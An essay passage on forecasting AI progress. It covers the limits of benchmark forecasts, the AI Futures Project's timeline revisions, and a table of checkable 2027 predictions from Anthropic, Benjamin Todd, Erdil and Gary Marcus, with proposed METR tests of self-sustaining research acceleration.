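Benchmark forecasts usually resolve within a year or two, so forecasters can build a track record and learn from it. But forecasts more than a few years ahead are hard even to write down. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out in May 2025 that nobody could predict the benchmark scores of 2027's systems, because tests hard enough to challenge them didn't exist.

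Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores also don't show who is right about the larger dispute, because people on both sides can expect high scores. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. But someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work can predict high scores and still give a late date for human-level AI. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

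No forecast of self-sustaining acceleration has come true yet, and most of those in the table are for dates still years away. A forecaster with an excellent record of predicting benchmark results may be no better than others at predicting how quickly research ideas run out.

Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If Lifland knew in August that he would probably move his dates earlier in November, he should have moved them in August. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later through 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. Three moves in the same direction could be bad luck, or the group could have reacted too little each time.

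Some evidence suggests that the group was learning. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters named in advance what would change their dates: a METR trend that was clearly speeding up, good studies of uplift, and revenue from AI coding. The August update used the last two. Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, also believes the group follows its calculations. In a remark quoted on the wiki page *AI Futures Project*, he notes that it had short timelines when most people's were long, and moved its dates later just as others were shortening theirs. In November, however, it moved in the same direction as many other forecasters, largely because of the same report.

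A group could show more clearly that it is learning by publishing, before a major result, how it would revise its forecast. It might say that an acceleration of 1.3 at Anthropic would leave its median unchanged and that an acceleration of 2 would move it a year earlier. Readers could then compare the actual revision with the planned one.

### Predictions to check in 2027

Anthropic's forecast has one of the earliest deadlines. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching Nobel laureates' in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this testable by counting the prediction as clearly wrong if no such system exists by the start of July 2027. Its author gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

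The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation to estimate when Claude will lead the company's research. Marcus has bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI won't be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and writing a Pulitzer-quality book. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he does, so Brundage needed to be more than 91% confident for the bet to favour him.

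| Deadline in 2027 | Prediction | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Anthropic: powerful AI exists | Compare released and internal systems with Redwood Research's definition |
| Mid-year | Todd: Claude leads Anthropic's research, with near-full automation plausible by December | Anthropic's ratings, which stood at 26% in August 2026 |
| 31 December | AI Futures Project: a superhuman AI researcher has probably arrived | See whether a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
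| 31 December | Erdil: AI can beat any game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed | Independent trials |
| 31 December | Marcus: AI can do fewer than eight of the ten tasks | A panel of judges |

Erdil's predictions are the easiest for outsiders to test, because anyone can choose a game or a basket of laundry to test them with. The AI Futures Project's milestone depends on what a company would be willing to give up, and no company is likely to give it up just to find out. Outsiders might have to judge by whether research continues at full speed when most of the staff are doing something else.

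None of these predictions directly tests self-sustaining acceleration. METR could repeat its assessment in October 2027, with the same index and similar access, to see whether Anthropic's pace of model improvement had kept rising while its computing power grew no faster than before. Another doubling would be hard to reconcile with Naam's estimate of weak feedback. If the pace were still about the same as in 2026, Kokotajlo would have to explain why the acceleration had stopped.
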